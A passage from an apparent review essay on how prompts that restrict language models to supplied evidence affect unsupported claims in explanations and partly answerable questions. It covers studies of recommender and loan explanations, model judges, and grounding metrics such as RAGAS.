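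*Sufficient Context* (2024) reports a similar effect in question answering. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt reduced the share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined from 84.1% to 52%. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of this drop was appropriate, because the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions that the documents did not settle, and the researchers suspect that having any material makes a model more confident. These are older models, and the comparison is between some documents and none, so it supports the general idea more than the specific claim about E3.

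### Where the bounded prompt raised the score

The three models, three datasets and three levels of evidence make 27 combinations. The bounded prompt lowered the average score in 22 of them and raised it in these five:

| Combination | EO score, open to bounded | Flags per explanation | Change | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GLOBEM, E2 | 0.023 to 0.038 | 0.37 to 0.61 | +64.3% | 4.82 |
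| Llama, GLOBEM, E3 | 0.016 to 0.025 | 0.26 to 0.40 | +51.3% | 2.95 |
| Llama, CollegeExperience, E3 | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.26 to 0.42 | +67.1% | 4.21 |
| Qwen, CollegeExperience, E2 | 0.151 to 0.160 | 2.42 to 2.56 | +6.1% | 1.46 |
| Qwen, CollegeExperience, E3 | 0.090 to 0.093 | 1.44 to 1.49 | +3.9% | 0.70 |

The 64% rise in the first row is an increase of 0.24 flags, or about one more flag for every four explanations. On the same GLOBEM days with the same level of evidence, GPT-5-nano's score fell by 59%, which is two flags per explanation. The fall is about eight times as large as the rise, even though the percentages are similar. Percentages also obscure the size of the change in the second and fourth rows. Both are increases of about 0.14 flags, but this is a 51% increase for Llama, which started from almost nothing, and only 6% in the other row.

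A small change can still be statistically reliable. The paired t-test takes the difference between the bounded and open scores for each day and computes:

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of pairs)

The result depends on the size, consistency and number of the differences. The first row has 300 pairs with an average difference of 0.015, and the t-statistic of 4.82 implies a standard deviation of about 0.054, or less than one flag. Dividing that by √300 gives a standard error of 0.003, so the average difference is nearly five times its standard error. Llama's rise is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though it is only a quarter of a flag. Qwen's increase in the fourth row was just as large as Llama's in the second but wasn't statistically significant, because Qwen's differences varied about twice as much from day to day.

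With 27 tests, a few results could look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes a standard correction for this, Holm's procedure. All three of Llama's increases remain significant when this correction is applied to the published t-statistics.

Zhu and colleagues advise caution about these reversals because the starting scores were so low, and take them as a sign that added evidence and added rules don't always work together. The bounded prompt may also have caused the reversals more directly, because its rule about separating observations from interpretations could lead a model to add interpretations when it would otherwise have only listed the readings.

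### Tests that pool several pairs per day

Each day provides one pair of scores for each combination of model and level of evidence. The tests of a model's overall result in a dataset use three pairs per day, one for each level of evidence. The tests for a whole dataset also combine the three models, so they use nine pairs per day, or 2,700 pairs from 300 days in GLOBEM.

An ordinary paired t-test wrongly treats these pairs as independent. If a day's record suggests a story at E1, it probably does at E3 too. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how ignoring this kind of dependence makes results look more precise than they are. One of his examples is a maths test with 250 questions, each translated into several languages to give 2,500 in all. Treating the 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Grouping the versions of each question together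 nearly doubled it, to 1.62.

The consequences for the audit are limited. If a day's three pairs were perfect copies of each other, the t-statistics for each model's overall result would shrink by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. GPT-5-nano's absolute t-statistics, which range from 39.7 to 44.7, would still be far above the usual threshold of about 1.96. Only Qwen's 5.9% reduction in CollegeExperience is in doubt, because its absolute t-statistic is 2.37 and even a modest correction would take it below the threshold. Days from the same student are also related, mostly in StudentLife, where 45 students supplied all 229 days. It would be safer to say that the bounded prompt reduced Qwen's overreach in two datasets and had no clear effect in the third.

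### What three models can show

GPT-5-nano's score fell by at least 55% in all nine combinations, while Qwen's never fell by more than 27%. The choice of days is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap. The audit can't identify the cause, because the models differ in size, developer and training. Zhu and colleagues included them to check whether the findings held across model families, and they say the results are not a ranking.

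Size alone poorly explains the difference between Llama and Qwen. Llama responded more, although it has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and Qwen has about 7 billion. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's product page, *GPT-5 nano*, gives a parameter count for GPT-5-nano. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates relative sizes from how many obscure facts a model can recall, and it places nano at the bottom of the GPT-5 family, but this doesn't establish whether nano is larger or smaller than Qwen.

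GPT-5-nano can also produce reasoning tokens, which are working text written before the answer, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B have no such built-in step. Going through the six rules one by one before answering could plausibly help a model obey them. Researchers could test this easily by running GPT-5-nano at different reasoning settings. To isolate the effect of size, they would need several models of different sizes from one family with similar training.

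OpenAI now labels the August 2025 version of GPT-5-nano as deprecated and recommends GPT-5.6 Luna for most new work of this kind. A developer who follows that advice can't assume the 60% reduction will carry over to the newer model.

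## Explaining recommendations and model decisions

The models in the sensor-data audit explained a person's day, but companies also use language models to explain the output of other programs, such as why a streaming service suggested a film or why a lender's software rejected an application. Unsupported claims are easy to make in these explanations because the language model has the output and some of the inputs, but usually not the steps between them.

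Suppose a service recommends a thriller to everyone because it is the week's most-watched film. The explainer receives the title and one subscriber's history, which is full of thrillers, and writes, "We picked this because you love thrillers." The film is a thriller and the subscriber does love them, but the service didn't use the history to choose the film. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) distinguishes false claims about an item from claims about a user's tastes that the history doesn't support. The explanation contains neither, and only a comparison with the recommender would show that the stated reason is false.

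Developers of software that scores loan applications can compute part of the reason for a score. SHAP, a common method, gives each input a number for how far it moved a particular prediction up or down. But these numbers can be misleading. In the credit model that Pratama and Tseng (2026) built for *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because the lender's own loan grade already reflected it. An explanation that followed the numbers faithfully would leave out past defaults, even though they affected the decision through the grade.

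### Four prompts and three recommenders

Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared four prompts in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, a paper for a workshop at the UMAP 2026 conference. They used music-listening records from Last.fm and film ratings from MovieLens, and trained three kinds of recommender on each:

- The nearest-neighbour recommender finds the 50 users most similar to a person and suggests what they chose.
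- The matrix-factorisation recommender represents each user and item by 64 learned numbers, which have no plain meaning, and suggests items whose numbers match the user's.
- The popularity recommender ranks items by how many interactions they have had, and ignores the user's tastes.

Each recommender made five suggestions for each of 50 users per dataset. Every suggestion received one explanation from a fill-in-the-blanks template and four from GPT-4.1-mini, one per prompt. All four prompts named the recommended item and briefly described how the recommender works.

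| Prompt | What it adds | Resemblance to a bounded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing | Little. It supplies almost no evidence, but doesn't forbid guessing. |
| Context-rich | The user's profile, favourite artists or genres, and recent choices | None. It adds evidence without restricting the model to it. |
| Chain-of-thought | The same context, and an instruction to analyse the user's preferences before explaining | Some. The analysis is a little like listing observations first. |
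| Persona | The same context, and an instruction to write as a critic for a newsletter | None. It changes the tone. |

The paper doesn't describe any instruction to use only the supplied evidence or to admit gaps, so none of the four prompts is bounded. Comparing them can show whether wording affects grounding in general, but not how much a bounded prompt would help.

GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge. It rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy, and wasn't shown which prompt had produced it. Accuracy here means that the explanation fits the user's known preferences. This is the study's closest thing to a measure of grounding, but it doesn't count unsupported claims, so their rate can't be calculated from it. The table lists the accuracy scores for music, then films.

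| Explanation | Nearest-neighbour | Matrix-factorisation | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 5.00, 4.43 | 4.98, 4.32 | 2.76, 3.27 |
| Minimal | 4.89, 4.26 | 4.87, 4.29 | 2.59, 3.49 |
| Context-rich | 4.52, 4.59 | 4.60, 4.53 | 4.59, 4.46 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.81, 4.63 | 4.87, 4.64 | 4.75, 4.53 |
| Persona | 4.60, 4.61 | 4.68, 4.61 | 4.62, 4.53 |

The context-rich, chain-of-thought and persona prompts contain the same facts, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. Chain-of-thought had the highest average accuracy of the three, ahead of context-rich by 0.24 points for music and 0.07 for films. Oshchepkov and Tommasel suggest that reasoning first helps ground an explanation in the user's data. They also see a trade-off between expressive writing and grounding, but the evidence for this is thin. The persona prompt scored below chain-of-thought but slightly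 above context-rich, and its lead over context-rich did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Writing as a critic raised persuasiveness by about 0.3 points over the context-rich prompt and lowered transparency by about 0.1.

The popularity column shows a more serious problem with the scores, because the judge gave higher scores to explanations that made an impersonal recommendation look personal. A popularity template can only mention the item's broad appeal, which is the whole reason for the recommendation. For music, these templates averaged 1.01 for transparency, where the lowest possible score is 1. The three prompts that included the user's tastes scored between 3.40 and 3.71 for transparency across the two datasets, and their accuracy scores were also much higher than the templates'.

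The judge's inputs make this less surprising. The paper lists them as the user's profile, the recommended item and the explanation, but not the recommender's method. With only those inputs, a judge can check whether a film suits someone but not why the system chose it. Oshchepkov and Tommasel recognise the danger that users will be convinced by explanations that don't reflect the system's real logic. But they also suggest that designers can use such explanations to provide "high-quality user-facing justifications even for simple or opaque models", which is hard to reconcile with that warning.

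The prompts ranked in broadly the same order when Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote the explanations. But GPT-4.1-mini judged those explanations too, so the agreement may partly reflect the judge's preferences.

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) scores explanations more directly, by splitting each one into separate statements and comparing them with what the user wrote in product reviews. Precision is the share of the explanation's statements that the reviews support, and recall is the share of the relevant review statements that the explanation includes. Together they would catch both unsupported statements and omissions, but they test claims about the user and the product, not about the recommender.

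The popularity recommender would make a good test of a bounded prompt because the reason for its recommendations is known and is the same for every user. Researchers could give a model the user's history, ask why the system recommended an item, and count the explanations that wrongly cite the user's tastes as the cause. They could then add an instruction to state only the documented reason and see how far the count fell.

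### One template, marked

Oshchepkov and Tommasel quote only one explanation in full, a template for the nearest-neighbour recommender, used when someone already listens to the recommended artist. The table covers each of its claims separately.

| Claim | Could the explainer know it? |
|---|---|
| The user "frequently" listens to the artist. | Yes. The listening history settles it. |
| "Users with similar listening habits" played the track. | Yes. This is how the recommender chooses tracks. |
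| Those users "enjoyed" it. | No. The records show what people played, not what they liked. |
| The system recommended the track "because" the user listens to the artist. | No. The recommender compares users' histories and doesn't consider artists as such. |

Listening to the artist may well have helped produce the recommendation, since it would make the user resemble other fans, who would have played more of the artist's tracks. But the template's inputs don't establish that it did so for a particular recommendation. Oshchepkov and Tommasel call the templates "factually grounded", and the judge gave the nearest-neighbour templates for music an average accuracy score of 5.00. Removing one word would fix most of the problem: "Listeners with similar histories played this track. You also often listen to this artist."

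### When the prompt contains the real reason

Some recommenders can output a record of how they reached a choice. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used a recommender that searches a network of films, genres, actors and users, and returns the path it followed. A path might run from a user to *Interstellar*, which they watched, then to the drama genre, and then to the recommended film *Dark Water*.

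The researchers wrote 18 prompts that varied in whether they included this path, the user's viewing history, a description of the user's expertise, and a stated goal of making the system more transparent. All 18 included the instruction to be "as detailed as possible" within a paragraph. Two of the researchers read ten explanations from each prompt. When the prompt had no information about the user's preferences, the model, gpt-oss 120b, made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, as did two other models.

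When the prompt contained both the path and the history, the model used the path and left out the rest of the history. Wardatzky and colleagues list this as a limitation, but a bounded prompt should have this effect, because the other films in the history were not part of the path. The model kept to the actual reason for the recommendation without being instructed to. Supplying the reason, where one exists, may therefore reduce unsupported claims more than an instruction not to invent one.

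In a study with 216 participants, the highest-rated explanations came from a prompt that described the user as a casual viewer and asked for transparency, but included neither the user's history nor the path. They averaged 3.63 out of 5 across six qualities, compared with 3.12 for explanations from the path alone. Fourteen model judges also rated the path-only explanations lowest, at 2.61. Some of this gap probably reflects length, since the path-only explanations averaged about one sentence and both people and models rated longer texts higher. Participants were also rating recommendations made for someone else, so they couldn't check an invented history against their own memories. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat high scores for transparency or satisfaction as evidence of grounding.

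### Templates and model answers in dialogue

Feustel, Rach and colleagues used a prompt much closer to a bounded one in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, a paper for an ECAI 2025 workshop. They took real conversations in which people questioned a system about its predictions of credit or diabetes risk. The original system answered from templates, and the researchers had a GPT model write new answers to 20 of the questions. They identify the model as GPT-4.1 in one place in the paper and GPT-4o in another.

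Each prompt contained the person's data, the prediction, the relevant explanation data and the conversation so far. The instructions were to rely only on this information, invent nothing, and be helpful and conversational. The paper mentions no instructions about missing data, separating inference from observation, or expressing uncertainty. The study had no open prompt for comparison, so it shows how well one restricted prompt worked but not whether the restriction helped.

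Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated the answers, though not everyone rated all 20. The instructions told them to treat any content missing from the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible, which is close to the definition of an unsupported claim. But the raters scored each answer's factual correctness from 1 to 5 and did not count its errors, so the study provides no error rates. The table shows average correctness, first for the template and then for the model.

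| Type of explanation | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge (supplied text about the subject) | 4.52, 4.60 | 4.09, 4.29 |
| Similar cases | 4.60, 4.20 | 3.17, 3.80 |
| Counterfactuals (changes that would alter the prediction) | 4.49, 3.68 | 3.17, 3.77 |
| SHAP values | 4.55, 2.35 | 3.91, 3.29 |

Feustel and colleagues describe the errors in general terms. When explaining counterfactuals, the model sometimes added assumptions or left out one of the conditions that would have changed the prediction. When explaining SHAP values, it misread numbers and directions. The system's bar charts reversed the usual axis to make them easier for users, and although the prompt explained this, the model sometimes went back to the usual reading. The model handled domain knowledge best, probably because it only had to rephrase text.

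Telling a model not to add information does little to stop it from misreading a chart. In the SHAP cases, the model used the supplied evidence but misinterpreted it. Stating the data more plainly, as in "high glucose raised the predicted risk", might help more than a stricter prompt.

The correctness scores are also unreliable because raters barely agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for laypeople, even among the three people in each group who agreed most. Experts agreed somewhat better about SHAP (0.295), where the difference was also largest, but that result is based on five answers, and some participants' SHAP graphs had failed to load. Both groups found the model's answers much more useful than the templates. Laypeople overall also rated them slightly more correct, while experts rated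 them clearly less correct, so a product team that asked only its ordinary users would probably have replaced the templates.

### A loan explanation that reversed the evidence

Pratama and Tseng's credit system gives an example of misread evidence. A 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 applied to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the chance of default at 94%. Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, then wrote an explanation that attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture. In the numbers behind the prediction, age, income and the venture had all lowered the risk. The size of the loan had raised the risk by far the most, but the explanation didn't mention it.

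Pratama and Tseng suggest that what the model had learned about credit in general overrode the supplied numbers, and they conclude that constrained prompting is not enough. They acknowledge that one explanation from a small, old model can't establish how often this happens. Their prompt is also less constrained than the conclusion implies. The printed version limits the list of main factors to four, but it doesn't tell the model to use only those factors. It also asks how the case compares with "typical patterns" without supplying any typical cases, so Phi-2's claim that the applicant resembled other high-risk borrowers had no support in the prompt.

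They propose three automatic checks on the finished text: whether each factor it names was on the supplied list, whether it gives the right direction for each, and whether it mentions the most important one. This explanation fails all three. The last check is especially useful with a bounded prompt, because it would catch an explanation that avoided errors by leaving out the main reason.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five models the comparison data that Phi-2 lacked. The models explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education, and each prompt included averages or distributions for accepted applicants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could therefore tell one applicant that a 48-month loan was much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. Even so, the models made plausible but false statements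 about some applicants' data. These errors led to differences in accuracy between social groups, which a more faithful model removed.

The same experiment varied whether the prompt disclosed characteristics such as sex, age or race. The prompt correctly said that the decision software had not used them, but disclosing them still changed the explanations. Some groups received less explanation or a more negative account. Leaving the characteristics out removed most of these differences. A direct instruction to ignore them might have worked better than saying the software hadn't used them, but leaving them out doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

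## Questions that the supplied material answers only in part

People often ask several questions at once, and the supplied material may answer only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the university requires, and whether a grade average is high enough. If the assistant's material covers only the first two, a model will invent the third answer if it answers everything and withhold two good answers if it declines the whole question. A reply can also invent one answer and withhold another, and a single verdict on the whole reply would not show both errors.

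Earlier tests mostly gave one verdict per question. *Sufficient Context* sorts questions into two classes by whether the supplied documents allow a plausible answer, and it counts incomplete documents as insufficient. On 52 questions that people had labelled insufficient, five models declined 50% to 73% and gave wrong answers to 15% to 40%. The published prompt told models to use only the search results but didn't mention declining, so a version that did might have produced fewer wrong answers. The models answered the other 8% to 23% correctly, and the researchers counted these answers as successes even though the documents didn't settle the questions. Mohammadi would count them as unsupported claims. The researchers left finer grading of the documents to future work, and Mohammadi's pilot study begins that work by scoring each part of a question separately.

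Partly answerable questions seem to be harder. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition for language systems, reports scores for 47 such questions separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.61 on these and 0.78 on fully answerable questions, and two other models had similar gaps. The scores don't show whether the models lost points by inventing answers or by leaving them out.

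### Thirty cases and two prompts

The pilot has five scenarios from UK immigration, international education and software tooling, each with one three-part question. Mohammadi wrote the reference material so that each part depends on different facts, then supplied it in six combinations: the facts for each part alone, for parts one and two, for parts one and three, and for all three. Across the resulting 30 cases, the supplied facts cover 50 parts and leave 40 uncovered. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times with each prompt, so each model produced 450 answers to individual parts per prompt.

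Mohammadi repeated the cases with the models' usual random variation switched on, because switching it off had not made the answers stable. In earlier runs with it off, the verdicts on one case matched nine times out of ten on a single day. Six days later he repeated the case three times, and the model gave the opposite answer every time. A developer who tests an old prompt one week and a new one the next could easily mistake a shift like this for an improvement.

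The pilot's open prompt tells the model only that it is an advisory assistant and that the reference material follows. The bounded prompt adds "Answer only from the reference material above" and tells the model to say which parts of the question the material doesn't cover, instead of answering them from its own knowledge. It leaves out the other two instructions in a full bounded prompt, which are to separate observation from inference and to match confidence to evidence. The pilot's open prompt also lacks the instruction to flag weak evidence that was in the sensor-data audit's open prompt, so the pilot comes closer to comparing instructions with no instructions.

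### The health-surcharge case

In one scenario, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the material omits the answer to the second question. It states that the surcharge is payable and that dependants have the same entitlement to the National Health Service (NHS) as the main visa holder, but not what the payment buys.

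The material doesn't establish that healthcare is free for the whole family. "The same entitlement" only ties the family's position to the applicant's. If the applicant has to pay for prescriptions, for example, the family may have to as well, and the material doesn't settle whether either of them does. This gap is the kind of trap that Mohammadi's design requires in the incomplete versions of the material, because a model is more likely to fill a gap when the surrounding facts seem to point to an answer.

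A model judge reads the material, the question and the reply, and gives one of six verdicts on each part. The example sentences in this table are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the surcharge case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Covered, and answered from the material alone | "Yes, you have to pay the surcharge." |
| Answer plus claim | Covered and answered, with an unsupported claim added | "Yes, and you can pay it in instalments." |
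| Correct withholding | Not covered, and no claim made | "My material doesn't explain what the surcharge pays for." |
| Unsupported claim | Not covered, but the model makes a claim | "Healthcare is then free for all of you." |
| Unnecessary withholding | Covered, but not answered | "I can't tell you whether your family is covered." |
| Refusal | Declined on safety or policy grounds | "I'm not able to give immigration advice." |

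A model can withhold correctly by saying nothing about the part of a question that the supplied material doesn't cover. A hedged guess, such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on your visa", still counts as a claim. An added claim counts even if it is true. Advice counts only if it states a fact, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning doesn't count. Mohammadi keeps refusals separate because a model that refused more often would otherwise look more careful.

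### What the instruction changed

The table gives the results from the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mohammadi calculated the intervals by repeatedly redrawing the 30 cases at random, keeping each case's five answers together.

| Measure | Haiku, open | Haiku, bounded | Llama, open | Llama, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (share of uncovered parts) | 71% (55–86) | 0% (0–0) | 90% (86–94) | 6% (2–12) |
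| Added claims (share of covered parts) | 25% (15–35) | 2% (0–5) | 26% (18–35) | 8% (4–12) |
| Unnecessary withholding (share of covered parts) | 0% (0–0) | 0% (0–0) | 1% (0–2) | 7% (3–12) |
| Refusals (share of all parts) | 1% (0–4) | 0% (0–0) | 12% (3–23) | 2% (0–4) |
| Correct answers and correct withholding | 54% (42–66) | 99% (97–100) | 44% (34–54) | 87% (82–92) |

With the open prompt, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 140 of 196 uncovered parts and Llama on 161 of 178. The instruction to stay within the evidence almost eliminated these claims, a much larger effect than the two-fifths reduction in the sensor-data audit. Some of the difference is probably because the open prompt was barer than the one in the audit. The task is also easier, because the model has to notice that a fact is absent rather than explain an unusual day without proposing a cause. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based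 Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, likewise found that small models abstain reliably when evidence is missing, though not when it is misleading.

The interval of 0% to 0% for Haiku's unsupported claims understates the uncertainty. None of the cases contained such an error, so redrawing them could never produce one. Only 25 of the cases have uncovered parts. If a model behaved the same way in all five answers to a case, a true error rate of 11% would still produce no errors about one time in twenty. If every part were independent, a rate of 1.5% would do the same. The real uncertainty lies between these two figures.

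Llama withheld 7% of the covered parts with the bounded prompt, compared with 1% with the open one, while Haiku withheld none. Mohammadi describes this as a drawback of the instruction for the smaller model. However, Llama also refused less often with the bounded prompt, and the withholding rate excludes refused parts. The published figures imply that Llama left about 14% of covered parts unanswered with the open prompt, mostly through refusals, and between 6% and 12% with the bounded one. The instruction may therefore have left the user no worse off overall. Llama's refusal rate with the open prompt has a wide interval, so another set of questions could easily give a different result.

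About half of Llama's remaining unsupported claims came from the surcharge scenario, and most of the others came from a scenario about automating job applications. The paper doesn't break the results down by which parts the material covered, so it's unclear how many of the surcharge errors came from the version with the gap in the middle. That breakdown would show whether a tempting inference makes the instruction less effective.

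### Answers that make the material firmer

With the bounded prompt, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining failures were cases of strengthening, where the answer restates the material as firmer than it is. Mohammadi gives three examples.

| Material | Answer | What the answer loses |
|---|---|---|
| "many job sites prohibit bots" | "No" | Some sites may allow them. |
| "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" | "you need explicit consent" | A contract could also be enough. |
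| "most programmes require 6.5" | "the score needed is 6.5" | Some programmes have a different requirement. |

These seemingly minor changes can affect decisions. A student with a score of 6.0 who reads the last answer might not apply to a programme that would accept her. She would have little reason to doubt the answer, since the number comes from the material and the rest of the reply may be accurate. An invented score would be easier to catch, because a search of the material wouldn't find it.

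The form of the questions probably encourages the model to strengthen claims. Someone who asks whether a bot may apply for jobs on their behalf wants a yes or a no, and "many sites prohibit it" is neither. The instruction to use only the supplied material does little to prevent this, because a model that turns "most" into "all" has arguably still followed it. A rule to match confidence to the evidence addresses the problem more directly. Adding a line such as "keep qualifiers like 'most' and 'may'" to the bounded prompt and rerunning the 30 cases would be an easy way to test whether such a rule helps.

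Model judges also often miss edits that strengthen a claim. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to claims, kept those that at least two of three human readers thought made the claim stronger, and tested whether seven model judges changed their verdicts. On average, the judges changed their verdicts on 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but on only 23.5% of those that added an intensifier such as "substantially" and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. They also changed their verdicts on 5.5% of edits that didn't change the meaning, so a little of the apparent sensitivity is noise.

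Claude Haiku 4.5, the default judge in Mohammadi's pilot, was the most sensitive of the seven judges, but it missed 44% of all edits and half of those that made a claim firmer without widening it. Its grades also varied more than the other judges' when regrading the same claims. The pilot's judge had a different prompt, with an explicit rule about strengthening, so these rates don't apply directly to the pilot, but they make it likely that the 2% and 8% rates of added claims are too low.

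### The same answers under a second judge

Mohammadi tested this by rescoring all the answers with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model from the same developer. Each cell below gives the rate with Haiku as the judge, then with Sonnet.

| Answers | Unsupported claims | Added claims | Parts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, open prompt | 71%, 85% | 25%, 56% | 54%, 30% |
| Llama, open prompt | 90%, 93% | 26%, 41% | 44%, 32% |
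| Haiku, bounded prompt | 0%, 2% | 2%, 17% | 99%, 90% |
| Llama, bounded prompt | 6%, 9% | 8%, 19% | 87%, 81% |

The instruction still helps when the judge is changed. Unsupported claims fall from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. The effect on added claims looks smaller, particularly for Haiku, where the reduction is about 90% with one judge and 70% with the other. With Sonnet as the judge, both models still add something unsupported to more than one in six covered parts when explicitly told not to go beyond the material.

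The comparison between the two models depends much more on the judge. With the open prompt and Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama, with an interval of 1 to 19. With Sonnet as the judge, Haiku was 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 behind to 8 ahead. A developer would have picked Haiku based on the first result, but would have no reason to prefer either model based on the second. With the bounded prompt, Haiku led under both judges, by 12 and 9 points.

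The first judge, Haiku, may have favoured its own answers. Replacing it with Sonnet raised the measured rate of added claims by 31 points for Haiku's answers and 15 for Llama's, and self-preference would produce such a gap. But the rate rose substantially for both models, so most of the change looks like the result of the first judge's general leniency. The two models also write differently, and Haiku's style may include more of the additions that a lenient judge overlooks. Mohammadi concludes that the data can't separate these explanations.

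When a score changes with the judge, the new judge may be more accurate or just biased in a different way, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". Asking one judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't help much, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. On one benchmark, using five votes instead of one raised a small Qwen judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

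### Comparing the judge with a person

Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten replies by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each sample contained 30 parts.

| Round | Parts agreed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1: earlier rules, with no verdict for added claims | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2: verdict for added claims introduced | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3: clearer rules and bounded prompt, Haiku as judge | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
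| 3: the same replies, Sonnet as judge | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In round 3, Haiku and Mohammadi agreed on 0.67 of the parts. The published kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 0.31 by chance. They therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance, since (0.67 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) = 0.52.

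Agreement fell sharply once the judge had to look for added claims. It is easy to tell whether a reply answers a question, but both people and models have trouble telling whether the answer is slightly too strong. In round 2, Mohammadi attributed five of the twelve disagreements to his own mistakes, three to the judge and four to borderline cases. After round 3, he reread the ten disagreements with Haiku. The judge had missed three strengthened answers, but he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. He thought the judge's reading was better in two more cases and considered the last two borderline. On that reading, the judge was clearly wrong on only 3 of 30 parts. He knew the verdicts when he reread the cases, so this is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

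Sonnet's lead of two parts in 30 is too small to show that it is the better judge, so the higher rates of added claims it reports can't be treated as the correct ones. It may be catching errors that Haiku missed, flagging harmless paraphrases, or both.

A judge's record on other tasks doesn't settle how well it recognises epistemic overreach. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the labels 83.2% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.435. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 83.2% figure leaves out. On RewardBench, where the judge only has to pick the better of two answers, its kappa was 0.873, and it moved from 15th place to 6th. The kappa of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only judge in the sensor-data audit, ranged from 0.484 to 0.871 on the same two benchmarks,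 neither of which tests whether a judge can recognise overreach.

### Why RAGAS penalises correct withholding

Developers can also measure grounding with ready-made software. One such tool is RAGAS, which Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed for systems that answer from retrieved documents. A language model splits an answer into separate statements and checks whether the supplied text supports each one:

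faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements

This works poorly when the text is incomplete. In the surcharge case, for example, three hypothetical replies each answer the first and third parts correctly, with one statement per part.

| What the reply does about free healthcare | Supported statements | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| "I don't have that information." | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
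| "Healthcare is free for all of you." | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

When the supplied text answers only part of a question, admitting that the rest is unknown lowers the assistant's score as much as inventing an answer, because the text contains nothing about what the assistant knows. The assistant scores highest if it ignores the part that the text doesn't answer.

Mohammadi ran RAGAS on 20 of the hand-labelled replies, treating any score below 1 as a sign of an unsupported claim. All 20 scored below 1, including five he had judged clean, so RAGAS matched his labels on 15. No other cut-off separated the clean replies from the rest. The pilot's judge matched his labels on 19. RAGAS also gave lower scores for advice and simple arithmetic on the supplied figures.

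Es and colleagues reported that RAGAS agreed with people 95% of the time about which of two answers was more faithful. They had ChatGPT write the 50 questions for this test, with an instruction that the supplied text should answer each one in full, so the test did not cover cases where withholding an answer was correct.

DeepEval, another tool, can have the opposite problem. Its faithfulness score penalizes only claims that contradict the supplied text, so an invented answer passes if the text doesn't mention the subject. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a near-perfect score of 0.978 for answers written with no supplied text, compared with 0.893 to 0.902 for answers written from retrieved passages. On partly covered questions, RAGAS could make a bounded prompt look worse than it is because more of the answers mention gaps, and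 DeepEval scores might not show a drop in invented answers because those answers weren't penalized.

### What a larger test would need

Mohammadi presents the study as a pilot. He wrote the questions, the reference material and the scoring rules, and he alone labelled the replies. His labels can show whether a judge applies the rules as he meant them, but other readers might disagree with him about which replies paraphrase a claim and which strengthen it. Anthropic made both judges and one of the two models tested, so it would be useful to add a judge from another developer.

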